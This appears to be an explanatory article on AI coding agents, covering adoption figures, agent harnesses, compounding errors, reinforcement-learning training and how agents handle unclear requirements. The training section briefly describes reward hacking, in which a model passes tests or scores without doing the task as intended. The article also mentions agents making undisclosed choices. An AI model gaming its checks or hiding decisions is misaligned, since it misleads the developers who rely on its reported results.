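# AI Across the Software Development Lifecycle: From Code Suggestions to Multi-Step Agents

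## From code suggestions to coding agents

AI-assisted software development uses language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and code and can produce both) to build and maintain software. The first widely used tools, which appeared in 2021, finished the line a programmer was typing. By late 2026, a model can take a written task, search a project for the relevant files, edit them, run the tests and send the result to a human for approval. A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task in a loop, choosing actions such as reading files, editing them and running commands, and reacting to the results.

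How much of a programmer's job such a system can take over depends on what the job involves, and much of that is not writing code.

### One small feature, from request to operation

Engineers use the term software development lifecycle for the stages that software passes through: requirements, design, coding, testing, review, release, operation and maintenance. Suppose a company runs a web application that shows customers a table of their invoices, and one customer asks for a button that exports the table as a CSV file. (CSV is plain text with one row per line and commas between the values. Any spreadsheet program can open it.)

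The request leaves most of the feature open, including whether the file should hold every invoice or only those on the screen, which date format it should use, and who may download it. The team settles these questions in the requirements stage, and the answers form a specification, which states what the software must do. In the design stage, the team decides how the software will do it, including whether the server or the customer's browser builds the file and what happens when a customer has two million invoices.

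The developer writes the new code, perhaps thirty lines, in the project's repository, which stores the project's files and their history of changes. The developer also writes tests, short programs that run the export and compare its output with the right answer. One test might use a company name that contains a comma, because a careless export would split that name across two columns. The developer adds the new tests to the test suite, the project's collection of automated tests, most of which check that older features still work.

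The developer then opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues review before it joins the main code. This triggers continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of every proposed change. A colleague also reads the code and may notice a problem that no test covers, such as the export skipping the check on which invoices a customer may see. After approval, the developer merges the change into the main code. Release follows, along with deployment, the installation of the new version on the servers customers use, often for a small share of customers first.

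Once the feature is running, the team watches for errors and slow responses. A very large export at the end of the month might use up the server's memory, and someone would then have to trace the failure to a design decision and fix it. Maintenance lasts as long as the feature does, because each time someone adds a column to the table, the team has to decide whether to include it in the exported file.

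Gu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering*, make the same point about the field as a whole: code generation is only one part of software engineering. It is one of six entries in their list of tasks. The other five are:

- code transformation, which covers restructuring working code, moving it to another language or version, and making it faster
- testing and program analysis, including the repair of bugs
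- maintenance, which covers documentation, the review of pull requests and answering questions about a codebase
- scaffolding and meta-code, roughly the setup and build files around a program
- formal verification, which means proving mathematically that code meets its specification

Some of these tasks are hard to score. Restructuring should make code easier to read and extend without changing the program's behavior. Passing the tests is therefore only the minimum, and Gu and colleagues note that qualities like readability are difficult to quantify. Other tasks are large. Gu and colleagues cite one team's move from version 2.13 of the Scala language to version 3, which took a year and ran into incompatible libraries and a slower compiler.

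Gu and colleagues also rate tasks by scope (a single function, a file or class, a whole project) and by logical complexity. They observe that many popular coding benchmarks combine fairly hard logic with the smallest scope. The CSV export, by contrast, has easy logic, but doing it properly requires knowledge of the permission rules, the page layout and the customers.

### Who chooses the next step

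AI help with this work comes in four forms, which differ most clearly in who chooses the next step.

With autocomplete, the developer chooses every step. For example, the developer types the name of an export function, the model suggests the rest, and the developer presses a key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing. Suggestions usually cover a line or a function.

With chat, the developer still chooses what to use but can make larger requests, such as asking how to handle commas inside a value or asking for a complete export function. The model returns text. In basic chat, the developer copies that text into the repository, runs it, and pastes any error message back into the conversation.

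A single agent chooses its own steps within a task that a human sets. If told to add a CSV export, it might open the file that draws the table, write the function, run the test suite, read a failure and try again. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), a study of agent use on GitHub, distinguishes agents from older assistants by the size of their tasks and the autonomy with which they carry them out.

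In a team of agents, software also assigns the tasks. One agent may divide the job, a second write the export code, a third write tests for it, and a fourth review the result. The human sets the goal and may see nothing more until the job is finished.

Products blur these distinctions. Robbes and colleagues describe some developers who approve each of an agent's actions by hand and others who set the surrounding program to accept them all automatically. The distinctions still matter for oversight. An autocomplete user reads each suggestion as it arrives, but someone who delegates the whole export may see nothing until the pull request is finished. By then, the agent may have decided whether to include hidden columns in the file without mentioning it.

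### The tools since 2021

In 2021 OpenAI introduced Codex, a language model further trained on public code, and GitHub launched Copilot, an autocomplete tool built on it. Chat interfaces became widely used after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers in this period mostly tested models on self-contained problems that a few lines of code could solve.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, set a test much closer to ordinary work. Their benchmark uses real GitHub issues, which are typically bug reports or feature requests, from 12 popular Python projects. They built it in three steps:

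1. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from the 12 projects.
2. They kept those that the project had merged, that resolved an issue, and that also changed the project's test files.
3. They ran the tests from each pull request twice, without the human fix and then with it. They discarded any case in which no test went from failing to passing, along with cases that would not install or run.

That left 2,294 tasks. In each one, the model receives the issue text and the codebase and must return a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The evaluation program applies the patch and runs the tests. A task counts as resolved only if the patch applies and all the tests pass. Some of these tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, and the others (a median of 51 per task) check whether existing functions still work. A model's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

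The average codebase in the benchmark has 438,000 lines, and the average human fix changes about 33 of them. Finding where to make the change is therefore a large part of the problem.

The first scores were very low. Claude 2, an Anthropic model and the best performer in the original tests, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. This was partly because none of the models worked as an agent. A keyword search picked out files, and the model wrote its patch from those, unable to look at other files or run a test. When the search could return 27,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), in almost half the tasks it found none of the files that the human fix changed. But even when given exactly the files that the human fix changed, Claude 2 resolved only 4.8% of the tasks. With keyword search, its score fell from 1.96% to 1.22% as the limit on retrieved text rose from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens. Later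 systems have scored far higher, so these results are now of historical interest.

The scoring method has its own weakness. Its test oracle, which decides whether a program's output is right, is the set of tests that accompanied one particular human fix. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) lists the resulting problems, including overly specific tests and vague issue descriptions. In 2024 OpenAI and the benchmark's creators responded with a more reliable version, SWE-bench Verified, but a later audit found faults in that version too.

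Agents arrived while this benchmark was still new. In March 2024 the startup Cognition announced Devin, which it presented as an AI software engineer. SWE-agent followed from Princeton within weeks and gave a model an interface designed for working with a computer. The commercial products that many developers now use date from 2025. Anthropic released Claude Code in February. In April OpenAI reused the name of its 2021 model, Codex, for a new coding agent that runs in a developer's terminal, and in May it added a version that runs in the cloud.

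By late 2026, vendors had moved on to tools for managing many agents at once. *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) describes GitHub's October launch of Copilot Fusion, which selects one or more models for each step of a coding task. GitHub also showed an app that runs agent work across several repositories in parallel. Copilot has gone from completing lines of code to coordinating agents in about five years.

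### How widely developers use agents

Adoption figures come from surveys, vendors' own data, and telemetry, which here means researchers searching public repositories for traces left by agents. These sources measure different things, so their percentages are not interchangeable.

Most of the survey evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of respondents using AI tools of any kind, not only agents, rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. For *Agents on a leash* (2026), the company polled 1,100 developers and other professionals in April 2026, and 59% said they used agents at work, up from 31% in its 2025 survey. Daily use rose from 14% to 37%. Most had one agent in their workflow (69%), while 16% used several overlapping or coordinated agents.

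The jump is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The share of respondents using no AI also rose between those two surveys, from 14% to 21%, which suggests that the surveys may have reached rather different groups of people. The annual surveys are also not random samples. According to the notes to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), respondents choose to take part, and Stack Overflow finds them mainly through its own channels. Stack Overflow also reworded its question about AI use in 2026, so the latest answers are not fully comparable with earlier ones.

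GitHub, which sells a coding agent, publishes *Octoverse* (2026), an annual report on activity on its platform. Rojas (2026) gives the main figures in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. They opened 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March.

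The 40% figure counts proposed pull requests, some of which reviewers will have rejected, rather than lines, so it does not mean that AI wrote 40% of the code. However, GitHub can count only the agents it detects, and it describes the figure as a minimum. A rough calculation from the published numbers suggests that pull requests without a detected agent draft also grew, from around 90 million in March to perhaps 165 million in September. It seems unlikely that people working unaided produced all of that growth.

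Independent data give lower figures for established projects. Robbes and colleagues searched for agents' configuration files and for agents' names in the records of changes. Their earlier paper, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), estimated that 15 to 19% of GitHub projects had such traces in mid-October 2025. By February 2026 their estimate, based on 128,018 projects, was 22 to 29%. Both estimates include any project with a trace of an agent, even if agents did little of the work. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) uses a measure closer to GitHub's. Across a million open-source repositories, the share of pull requests with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026.

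Agent use looks much higher in new projects. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much!*, applied the same method to 12,794 projects started after late August 2025 and found traces of agents in 72 to 76% of them. This figure may be too high for new software in general. The sample includes only projects with at least 100 commits (saved sets of changes) and 5,000 lines of code, and agents help young projects reach those thresholds quickly. Many of the projects are also tools for AI agents, whose developers are not typical.

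Other evidence suggests an undercount of agent work. Developers can switch off the signatures that agents leave. The median commit that Robbes and colleagues classed as human added 29 lines in the new projects, compared with 10 in the older ones. They find such a large increase in human output implausible and suspect that many of these commits are unsigned agent work.

Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 66% of AI users worked with coding agents and 63% with chatbots. The survey drew more than 30,000 respondents. When developing with AI, 67% used it to generate code in areas they already knew and 61% to debug. Only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, which customers depend on.

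Answers about trust in the same survey offer a likely explanation. Stack Overflow (2026) reports that 48% of respondents trust AI output when they can easily verify it, while 7% trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions. A developer can check a function in familiar code within minutes, but a mistake in a production system may go unnoticed until customers run into it.

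## How a coding agent works, step by step

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a test, and it remembers nothing from one call to the next. To turn it into a coding agent, developers put it inside a harness, the program around the model that supplies its tools, context, permissions and stopping rules. The harness calls the model repeatedly, in a loop that fits in a few lines:

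```
history = [instructions, tool descriptions, task]
repeat:
    context = fit history into the context window
    action  = model(context)
    if action is a final message: stop
    result  = run(action)
    append action and result to history
    if the step or cost limit is reached: stop
```

The context window is the limited amount of text a model can consider at one step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what it contains when OpenAI's Codex starts a run: general instructions, the available tools, the limits on what the agent may touch, the project's own instructions, the current folder and the user's request. The model then replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command". The harness carries out the tool call, appends the output to the text and calls the model again.

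In ordinary use, the loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* says that Claude Code stops when the model judges that it has finished or needs more information. That judgment can be wrong. Developers can also cap the number of turns or the money spent, but according to *How the agent loop works*, also from Anthropic, neither cap is on by default for agents built with Anthropic's development kit.

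### One bug, from report to fix

Suppose a program imports log files whose lines begin with dates such as "Mar 5". A user reports that the import crashes on lines dated "Feb 29". This Python function is at fault:

```python
def parse_log_date(text, year=None):
    parsed = datetime.strptime(text, "%b %d")
    return parsed.replace(year=year or datetime.now().year)
```

When the text contains no year, Python's `strptime` assumes 1900. That was not a leap year, so Python rejects February 29 before the last line of the function can supply the right year. A run that fixes the bug might go like this:

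| Step | New text in the model's context | Action the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bug report, the tool descriptions and the project's instructions | Search the repository for `strptime` |
| 2 | Three matches, with file names and line numbers | Read the file that handles log dates |
| 3 | The function above | Write a test that parses "Feb 29" with the year 2024, and run it |
| 4 | An error: the day is out of range for the month | Edit the function to join the year to the text before parsing |
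| 5 | The changed lines | Run the whole test suite |
| 6 | The new test passes, but an older test that gives no year fails, because the function tried to parse "None Mar 5" | Edit again, so that the function fills in the current year first |
| 7 | The changed lines | Run the whole test suite |
| 8 | All tests pass | Write a final message that describes the fix |

The first edit was wrong, but the error didn't show until the harness ran the older test. A model that had to return its patch in one go, as in the original SWE-bench experiments, would have submitted the broken version.

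The final version still crashes on "Feb 29" if the caller gives no year and the current year is not a leap year. No test covers that case, so the run ends with every test passing, and a reviewer has to ask what the function should do.

Real runs follow a similar pattern. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) reports that in successful runs, the agent began by reproducing the bug or searching for its cause. From about the fifth step, it mostly alternated between editing and running code.

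### What the harness supplies

For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines and gives the model a single tool, the shell, a text interface for typing commands. Commercial products are far larger. Much of their extra code handles safety, error recovery, cost and add-ons, but some of it changes what the model can see and do.

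File search lets the model look for code as many times as it needs, using the results of each search to guide the next. All eleven harnesses match exact text and file names. None finds code with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place passages of similar meaning close together. A likely reason is that a function usually has the same name wherever the code uses it, and a text search cannot go out of date while the agent is editing.

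To edit a file, the model often supplies a passage of existing text and its replacement. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness that blocks edits to any file the model has not read in the current session. After each edit to a Python file, the harness runs a quick check for problems such as syntax errors and undefined names, and adds the findings to the edit's result. The model can then fix a missing bracket before it uses a step to run the tests.

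The shell runs tests, build tools and almost any other command a programmer could type. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compared 13 open-source agents, which had between zero and 37 tools each. Every agent that let the model act on its own could read, search, edit and execute code. Shell commands can also delete files or contact other computers, so many harnesses add permission rules and a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach or damage.

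Project instruction files hold what a new colleague would need to know, such as the command that runs the tests or a rule against adding libraries. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md and can instead use AGENTS.md, a file meant for other coding agents. The harness includes the file's contents in every request, so the rules remain in the model's context however long the run lasts.

That matters because the rest of the history may not stay in the model's context. The model has no memory between calls, so each call has to include everything that has happened so far. If the fixed instructions take up 10,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, the hundredth call sends 109,000 tokens, and the hundred calls together send about 6 million. Providers reduce the computation by reusing earlier results when a new request begins with exactly the same text as the last one, and Bolin describes how carefully the Codex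 team avoids changing that text. The reused text still takes up the same room in the context window.

Harnesses therefore compress the history. The simpler method replaces old tool results, such as the contents of a file the model read fifty steps ago, with a short placeholder. The more thorough method asks a model to summarize the older part of the conversation. Fan and colleagues combined the two in a harness that inserted placeholders when the history reached 60% of the usable window and wrote summaries at 85%. This gave about the same success rate as either method alone, at a lower average cost. In 64 settings, they also let models retrieve the text a placeholder had replaced, but in 36 of those the models never did.

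Compression can drop important information. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may disappear, and recommends putting lasting rules in the project file. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, warns that safety constraints can be lost this way. An instruction never to touch the customer database seems irrelevant while the agent is obeying it, so a summary that keeps only what the task needs may leave it out.

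Claude Code keeps memory between sessions by writing notes to a file as it works, for example about the user's preferences. The model itself does not change. Each new session starts by loading the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the file, so a mistaken note can mislead later sessions until someone corrects it.

A sub-agent is a second loop that the main agent starts for part of a task. If the main agent needs to find everywhere a program parses dates, a sub-agent can read forty files in its own context window and return a list of five places. That list is added to the main agent's history instead of the forty files. But because the main agent sees only the list, it may not detect that the sub-agent skipped a folder.

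### How much the harness matters

In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested how the interface affects an agent's performance by running the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, with two different interfaces. The baseline agent had an ordinary Linux shell. Their system, SWE-agent, added a search tool that returned at most 50 results, a viewer that showed 100 lines of a file at a time, and an edit command that rejected changes containing syntax errors. On 300 SWE-bench tasks, the baseline solved 11.0% and SWE-agent solved 18.0%.

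The paper's headline gain is larger, at 10.7 percentage points, but in that comparison only SWE-agent was given a worked example of a solved task. The gain was 7 points when both systems had the example and 9 points when neither did, with SWE-agent scoring 16.3% and the baseline 7.3% in the latter case.

Yang and colleagues then changed one feature at a time. Removing the edit command lowered the score from 18.0% to 10.3%, and showing whole files instead of 100 lines lowered it to 12.7%. With a search tool that stepped through matches one by one, as many programs for humans do, the agent scored 12.0%. It did better with no special search tool (15.7%), because with the step-through tool the model tended to page through every match until it used up its spending budget or context. Removing the syntax check lowered the score by only 3 points, or nine tasks, which could be chance.

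Current models seem to need much less of this help. Liu and Han (*What Does a Harness Buy?*, 2026) ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent). They also repeated runs with nothing changed, which matters because an agent's behavior varies from run to run. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run changed the outcome on a median of 13% of tasks. Switching the harness also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

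A set of 45 tasks is too small to reveal modest differences, so Liu and Han also ran four of the models on 445 other tasks. In eight of twelve comparisons between harnesses, they could rule out a gap of more than 5 points. The clearest exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode, probably because OpenCode does not prompt the model to continue when a response hits the length limit.

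*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar result from three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The model's share would probably have been higher if the comparison had included a much weaker model.

Some recent experiments do find large effects, mostly where the context window is small or the model is weak. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to about 20,000 tokens. A harness that shortened old tool results and responded to stalled work raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. Fan and colleagues found that with a 32,000-token window, compression added an average of 35.7 points on SWE-bench Verified, largely because 79% of runs without compression overflowed the window and ended early. With a 128,000-token window, it added 2.7 points.

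The same study compared models of different sizes. Asking the smallest, Nemotron-3 30B, to keep a written plan raised its success rate by 11.6 points. For the 550B version, a plan cut costs by about 30% but lowered the success rate by 2 points. Removing the file and search tools and leaving only the shell cut the small model's success rate from 25.2% to 10.2% and raised the large model's from 65.8% to 69.4%. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because Mistral-Medium-3.5, a fairly strong model, lost 23 points in the same test.

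Harnesses still differ most in cost. Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with one model, and under 10% more with some others. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) report a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task between harnesses whose success rates were within 8 points of each other. They acknowledge that harnesses count tokens differently, which may explain part of the gap. The difference in cost may also be smaller than the difference in tokens, because providers charge less for repeated text. One vendor in Liu and Han's study charged about 3% of the normal price for it.

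People using a strong model with a large context window can therefore choose between established harnesses mainly on cost. The harness's design matters more for people running a small model on their own computer.

### Why small errors add up

The date bug took eight steps. A large feature may take hundreds, and each one is a chance to go wrong. If every step succeeds with probability *p* and a run has *N* steps, the chance that all of them succeed is

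P(success) = *p*^*N*

If each step has a 99% chance of success, the chance that every step succeeds falls to about 50% after 69 steps and about 37% after 100 (0.99^100).

If tests and other checks catch and repair nine errors in ten, the rate of lasting errors drops from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of completing 100 steps without one rises to 0.999^100 ≈ 90%. That chance falls to one half after about 690 steps. With these checks, an agent can take roughly ten times as many steps at the same risk, but the chance still falls as runs get longer, and at 1,000 steps it is back to 37%.

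This calculation assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that a single unrepaired error ruins the run. Neither assumption is quite true of real agents.

The formula is too pessimistic on average because tasks differ in difficulty. If half of all tasks are so easy that the agent never errs, and it succeeds at 98% of steps on the other half, its average reliability is still 99% per step. But on 100-step tasks, it completes all of the easy ones and 13% of the hard ones, or 57% overall, instead of the 37% given by the formula.

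Mistakes also lead to further mistakes. A model reads its own history at every step and may build on a wrong assumption in it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a 2025 study, calls this self-conditioning. It estimates that 20% to 48% of agent failures on three non-coding benchmarks had a cause resembling self-conditioning, but notes that judging individual steps is subjective. SWE-agent's edits show a similar pattern. An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%. Some of that drop must occur because hard edits are more likely to fail.

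Agents can also recover from errors, as in step 6 of the date example. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) includes recovery in the calculation by giving a run three possible states: clean, contaminated by an error, and beyond repair. Suppose that at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of passing beyond repair. With no recovery, about 11% of runs are still salvageable after 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 50% chance of returning to the clean state at each step, the figure is about 77%. These rates are only illustrative, but they show how much it helps to notice errors soon. However, the same paper cites an analysis of 2,518 runs in which agents seldom noticed their mistakes and, after making one, frequently never recovered.

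The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that agents' scores on a set of research-engineering tasks fitted the simple model, with a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. In the later *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he concludes that the failure rate probably falls as a task proceeds, so agents do better on very long tasks than his first model predicted. Errors could still lead to more errors within a run, because the overall failure rate can fall when tasks vary in difficulty. Hard tasks produce most of the early failures, and the remaining runs are disproportionately on easy tasks.

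The formula therefore shows why reliability per step matters, but it is poor at predicting whether a particular run will succeed. According to *The Horizon Gap*, actual runs tend to either go fine or go badly off course. Runs that go off course also tend to be long. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the median successful one, which is a practical argument for limiting steps or spending.

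### How models learn this work

A model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text and code. This teaches it what programs look like, but gives it little practice at searching a repository, running a test and reacting to the result. Developers add that practice with reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. AI companies publish few details of their current methods, but the basic procedure for coding is well known:

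1. Take a snapshot of a repository with a known bug, along with tests that fail now and should pass after a correct fix.
2. Have the model attempt the task several times in a harness. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
3. Run the tests on each result. Give a score of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.
4. Adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make the actions in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.
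5. Repeat with many thousands of other tasks.

In a common version of step 4, the training program compares each score with the average for the group. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so the program reinforces each success with a strength of 0.75 and discourages each failure with a strength of 0.25. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Training therefore needs tasks that the model can already solve some of the time.

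This method suits work where feedback is fast and a program can tell good results from bad ones. Tests for a date parser do this fairly well, but no test can determine whether code is readable. Developers can use human ratings or a second model to score such qualities, but people disagree, and the model being scored can learn to get high scores without writing better code.

Fast feedback matters because learning takes a great many attempts. If a test suite runs in two minutes, a company can score thousands of attempts in an afternoon by running them in parallel. But the consequences of a poor database design may take a year to appear, and by then many other decisions will have affected the result. Even on tasks with good tests, a long run is harder to learn from, because a single score at the end gives little information about which of 300 actions helped.

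The score also covers only what the tests check. The repaired date function would have earned full marks even though it still crashes on "Feb 29" when no year is given. In worse cases, a model learns to pass the tests or other scoring checks without doing the task as intended, which is called reward hacking.

Training can also make a model dependent on the tools it practiced with. When Fan and colleagues gave Nemotron-3 30B only a shell, it kept calling tools that were no longer available, and 66% of its runs on a benchmark of command-line tasks ended that way. Liu and Han cite work in which models trained on runs from one harness scored up to 29 points lower when moved to another.

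Automatic checks help both during training and when the model is in use. The kind of test that exposed the bad edit in step 6 would also have scored a practice attempt at the date bug. Some decisions have no such test, like whether the invoice export should include hidden columns. The model has probably had less useful practice with these, and the agent gets no error message if it chooses badly.

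## Turning a request into a specification and a plan

An agent has much less information to work with when planning (deciding what to build and how) than when coding. A request usually leaves out most of what a programmer needs to know, and many of the missing facts are only in people's heads, so the agent can't find them by searching files. Tests can't show whether the team chose the right thing to build, because someone has to make that choice before anyone can write them.

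For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents and surveyed 80. They found that as coding took less effort, long-standing work on requirements and coordination became more visible. One of the main difficulties was uncovering knowledge that nobody had written down.

### What "add CSV export" leaves out

Suppose an agent working on the invoice application receives only the words "add CSV export". From the repository, it can learn which function draws the table and how other downloads work. It probably can't learn:

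- whether an employee who may view invoices one at a time may also download all of them at once
- which character encoding (the rule for turning letters into bytes) the customer's software expects. UTF-8 is the usual choice, but Excel may show "Müller" as "MÃ¼ller" unless the file starts with a special marker, and some other programs read that marker as part of the first column's name
- what should happen when the file is too large to build while the customer waits
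- whether the file may include personal data, such as the email address of the person who approved each invoice, given that the company can't delete a copy on somebody's laptop

Two sensible guesses lead to quite different programs:

| | Program A: export this page | Program B: export the account |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | The 50 invoices on the screen | Every invoice since the account opened |
| Columns | The visible ones | Every stored field, including approvers' email addresses |
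| Where it runs | In the browser | On the server, as a background job |
| Permissions | The page has already checked them | The export needs its own check |
| Delivery | Immediate download | A link by email |

Either program could pass every test, because the agent would base both the code and the tests on the same guess. An accountant who needs the full year would find Program A useless, and a company with strict privacy rules might have to withdraw Program B.

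### Clarifying questions

The simplest remedy is for the agent to ask the user. It reads the request and some of the code, writes questions, and adds the answers to its context. This fails if the agent doesn't notice a gap, asks too late or stops asking too soon. To measure these failures, researchers remove details from tasks with known answers and give the full description to a second model, which simulates the user.

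*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a model to shorten the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, mainly by cutting code snippets and error messages. By default, the six models tested almost never asked about the missing details. When the instructions required them to ask, success rates rose by up to 74% relative to the short issue alone, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it had achieved with the full issue. The simulated user answering the questions could also reveal which files needed changing, which few people who report bugs would know, but Claude Sonnet 4 obtained that information in only 12% of issues.

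In a second experiment, the agents received either the complete or the shortened version of an issue and could choose whether to ask questions. When told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the shortened issues. Telling it that questions were critical to success cut this to 18%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked with any prompt, while Llama 3.1 70B, when encouraged more strongly, also asked about more than 90% of the complete issues. The test counted only questions in the first three turns, so it may have missed some later ones.

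Newer models still lose a great deal when details are missing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request, questioned a simulated client for as long as it liked, and then built the software without further help. It passed a task only if the software passed every acceptance test. Two of the nine models also did the tasks with no questions and with complete requirements:

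| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

When details were missing, these models lost more than nine tenths of their successes, and asking questions recovered between half and two thirds of the loss. The best model in the main experiment, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% after asking its own questions. Luna did at least as well when given complete requirements, and in the main experiment it cost about 10 cents a task, compared with $5.39 for Astra. On these jobs, then, good information helped about as much as using a far more expensive model. The agents could have obtained more information, because when they stopped asking, the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements on average, depending on the model.

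Li and colleagues instructed the agents to clarify important details. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) let the agents decide when to ask. They put three to five information gaps in each of 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in database queries. With full information, four models solved 67% to 85% of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts. When the models had to decide when to ask, they solved 1% to 9%, and their questions covered 24% to 36% of the gaps.

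The scoring exaggerates how weak the underlying skill is, because an agent must close every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 36% chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four only about 2% of the time (0.36^4). In real projects, a user can often correct a wrong guess afterward. The skill also seems trainable. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions that covered more of the gaps. The model then solved more tasks, and the gains carried over between the two kinds of work.

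How much a clarifying answer helps an agent depends on when it arrives. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a detail from each task and supplied it at a fixed point in the run. On general tool-use tasks, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts 80% of the time when the goal was clear from the start and 40% when it never became clear. The success rate was 78% when the goal was supplied after 10% of the run and 50% when it was supplied after 30%. Supplying it after 70% gave no benefit. In 300 separate sessions on office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two asked, their first question came about halfway through on average, which is too late to help much if the goal is unclear.

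But an agent that asks before looking at anything will miss gaps too. In the database half of HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description. Li and colleagues found that asking late can also hurt. Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26% when it could keep asking questions while it coded, perhaps because it confused old assumptions with new answers. An agent seems to do best when it reads first, then asks, then writes.

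### Planning before editing

Plan modes build that order into the harness. The agent can read files and ask questions but not edit anything, and the harness then shows the user a plan to approve or revise. For the CSV export, the plan might propose building the file on the server, reusing the invoice page's permission check and emailing any file over 10,000 rows, and the user can spot a wrong guess among these within a minute.

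*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that gives planning to a sub-agent with no editing tools. In an earlier version, the main agent switched itself into a read-only state and sometimes failed to switch back, so a person had to step in.

*Waypoint* (2026) cites an analysis of 16,991 agent runs in which suitable plans helped agents resolve issues, poor plans led to worse results than no plan, and agents often departed from the plan they had. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), a misleading hint about a program's architecture led models to produce 2.6 times as much reasoning as usual, compared with 1.4 times for a task with an ambiguous scope. The ambiguous tasks had the lowest success rate in that benchmark, at 83%.

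There is little evidence on what users gain from planning. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 24 people build spreadsheets with and without a plan mode. Participants preferred the plan mode and made fewer follow-up refinements with it, but their finished workbooks were about the same either way. Spreadsheets are easy to fix piece by piece, so planning may matter more for software.

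Plans also tend to skip the design step of comparing several ways to build something. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined plan files that developers had saved in open-source projects and found no attempts to clarify requirements or explore alternative designs. Developers may do that work in conversations they don't save. But an agent that goes straight to a list of edits for the CSV export has already chosen whether the export runs in the browser or on the server, and its judgment is less reliable on decisions like this that lack quick feedback.

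### Written specifications

Spec-driven development turns the plan into documents that stay in the repository. The developer supplies a rough request, and the agent usually drafts a specification, then a technical plan, then a task list, with a chance for human review after each. Most of these documents are ordinary prose, unlike formal specifications, which a computer can check. One thread through them might look like this:

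```
Requirement: The file contains only invoices the user may view.
Design:      The server builds the file and reuses the invoice page's check.
Tasks:       1. Move the check into a shared function.
             2. Call it from the export code.
             3. Test as a user who may view one invoice out of three.
```

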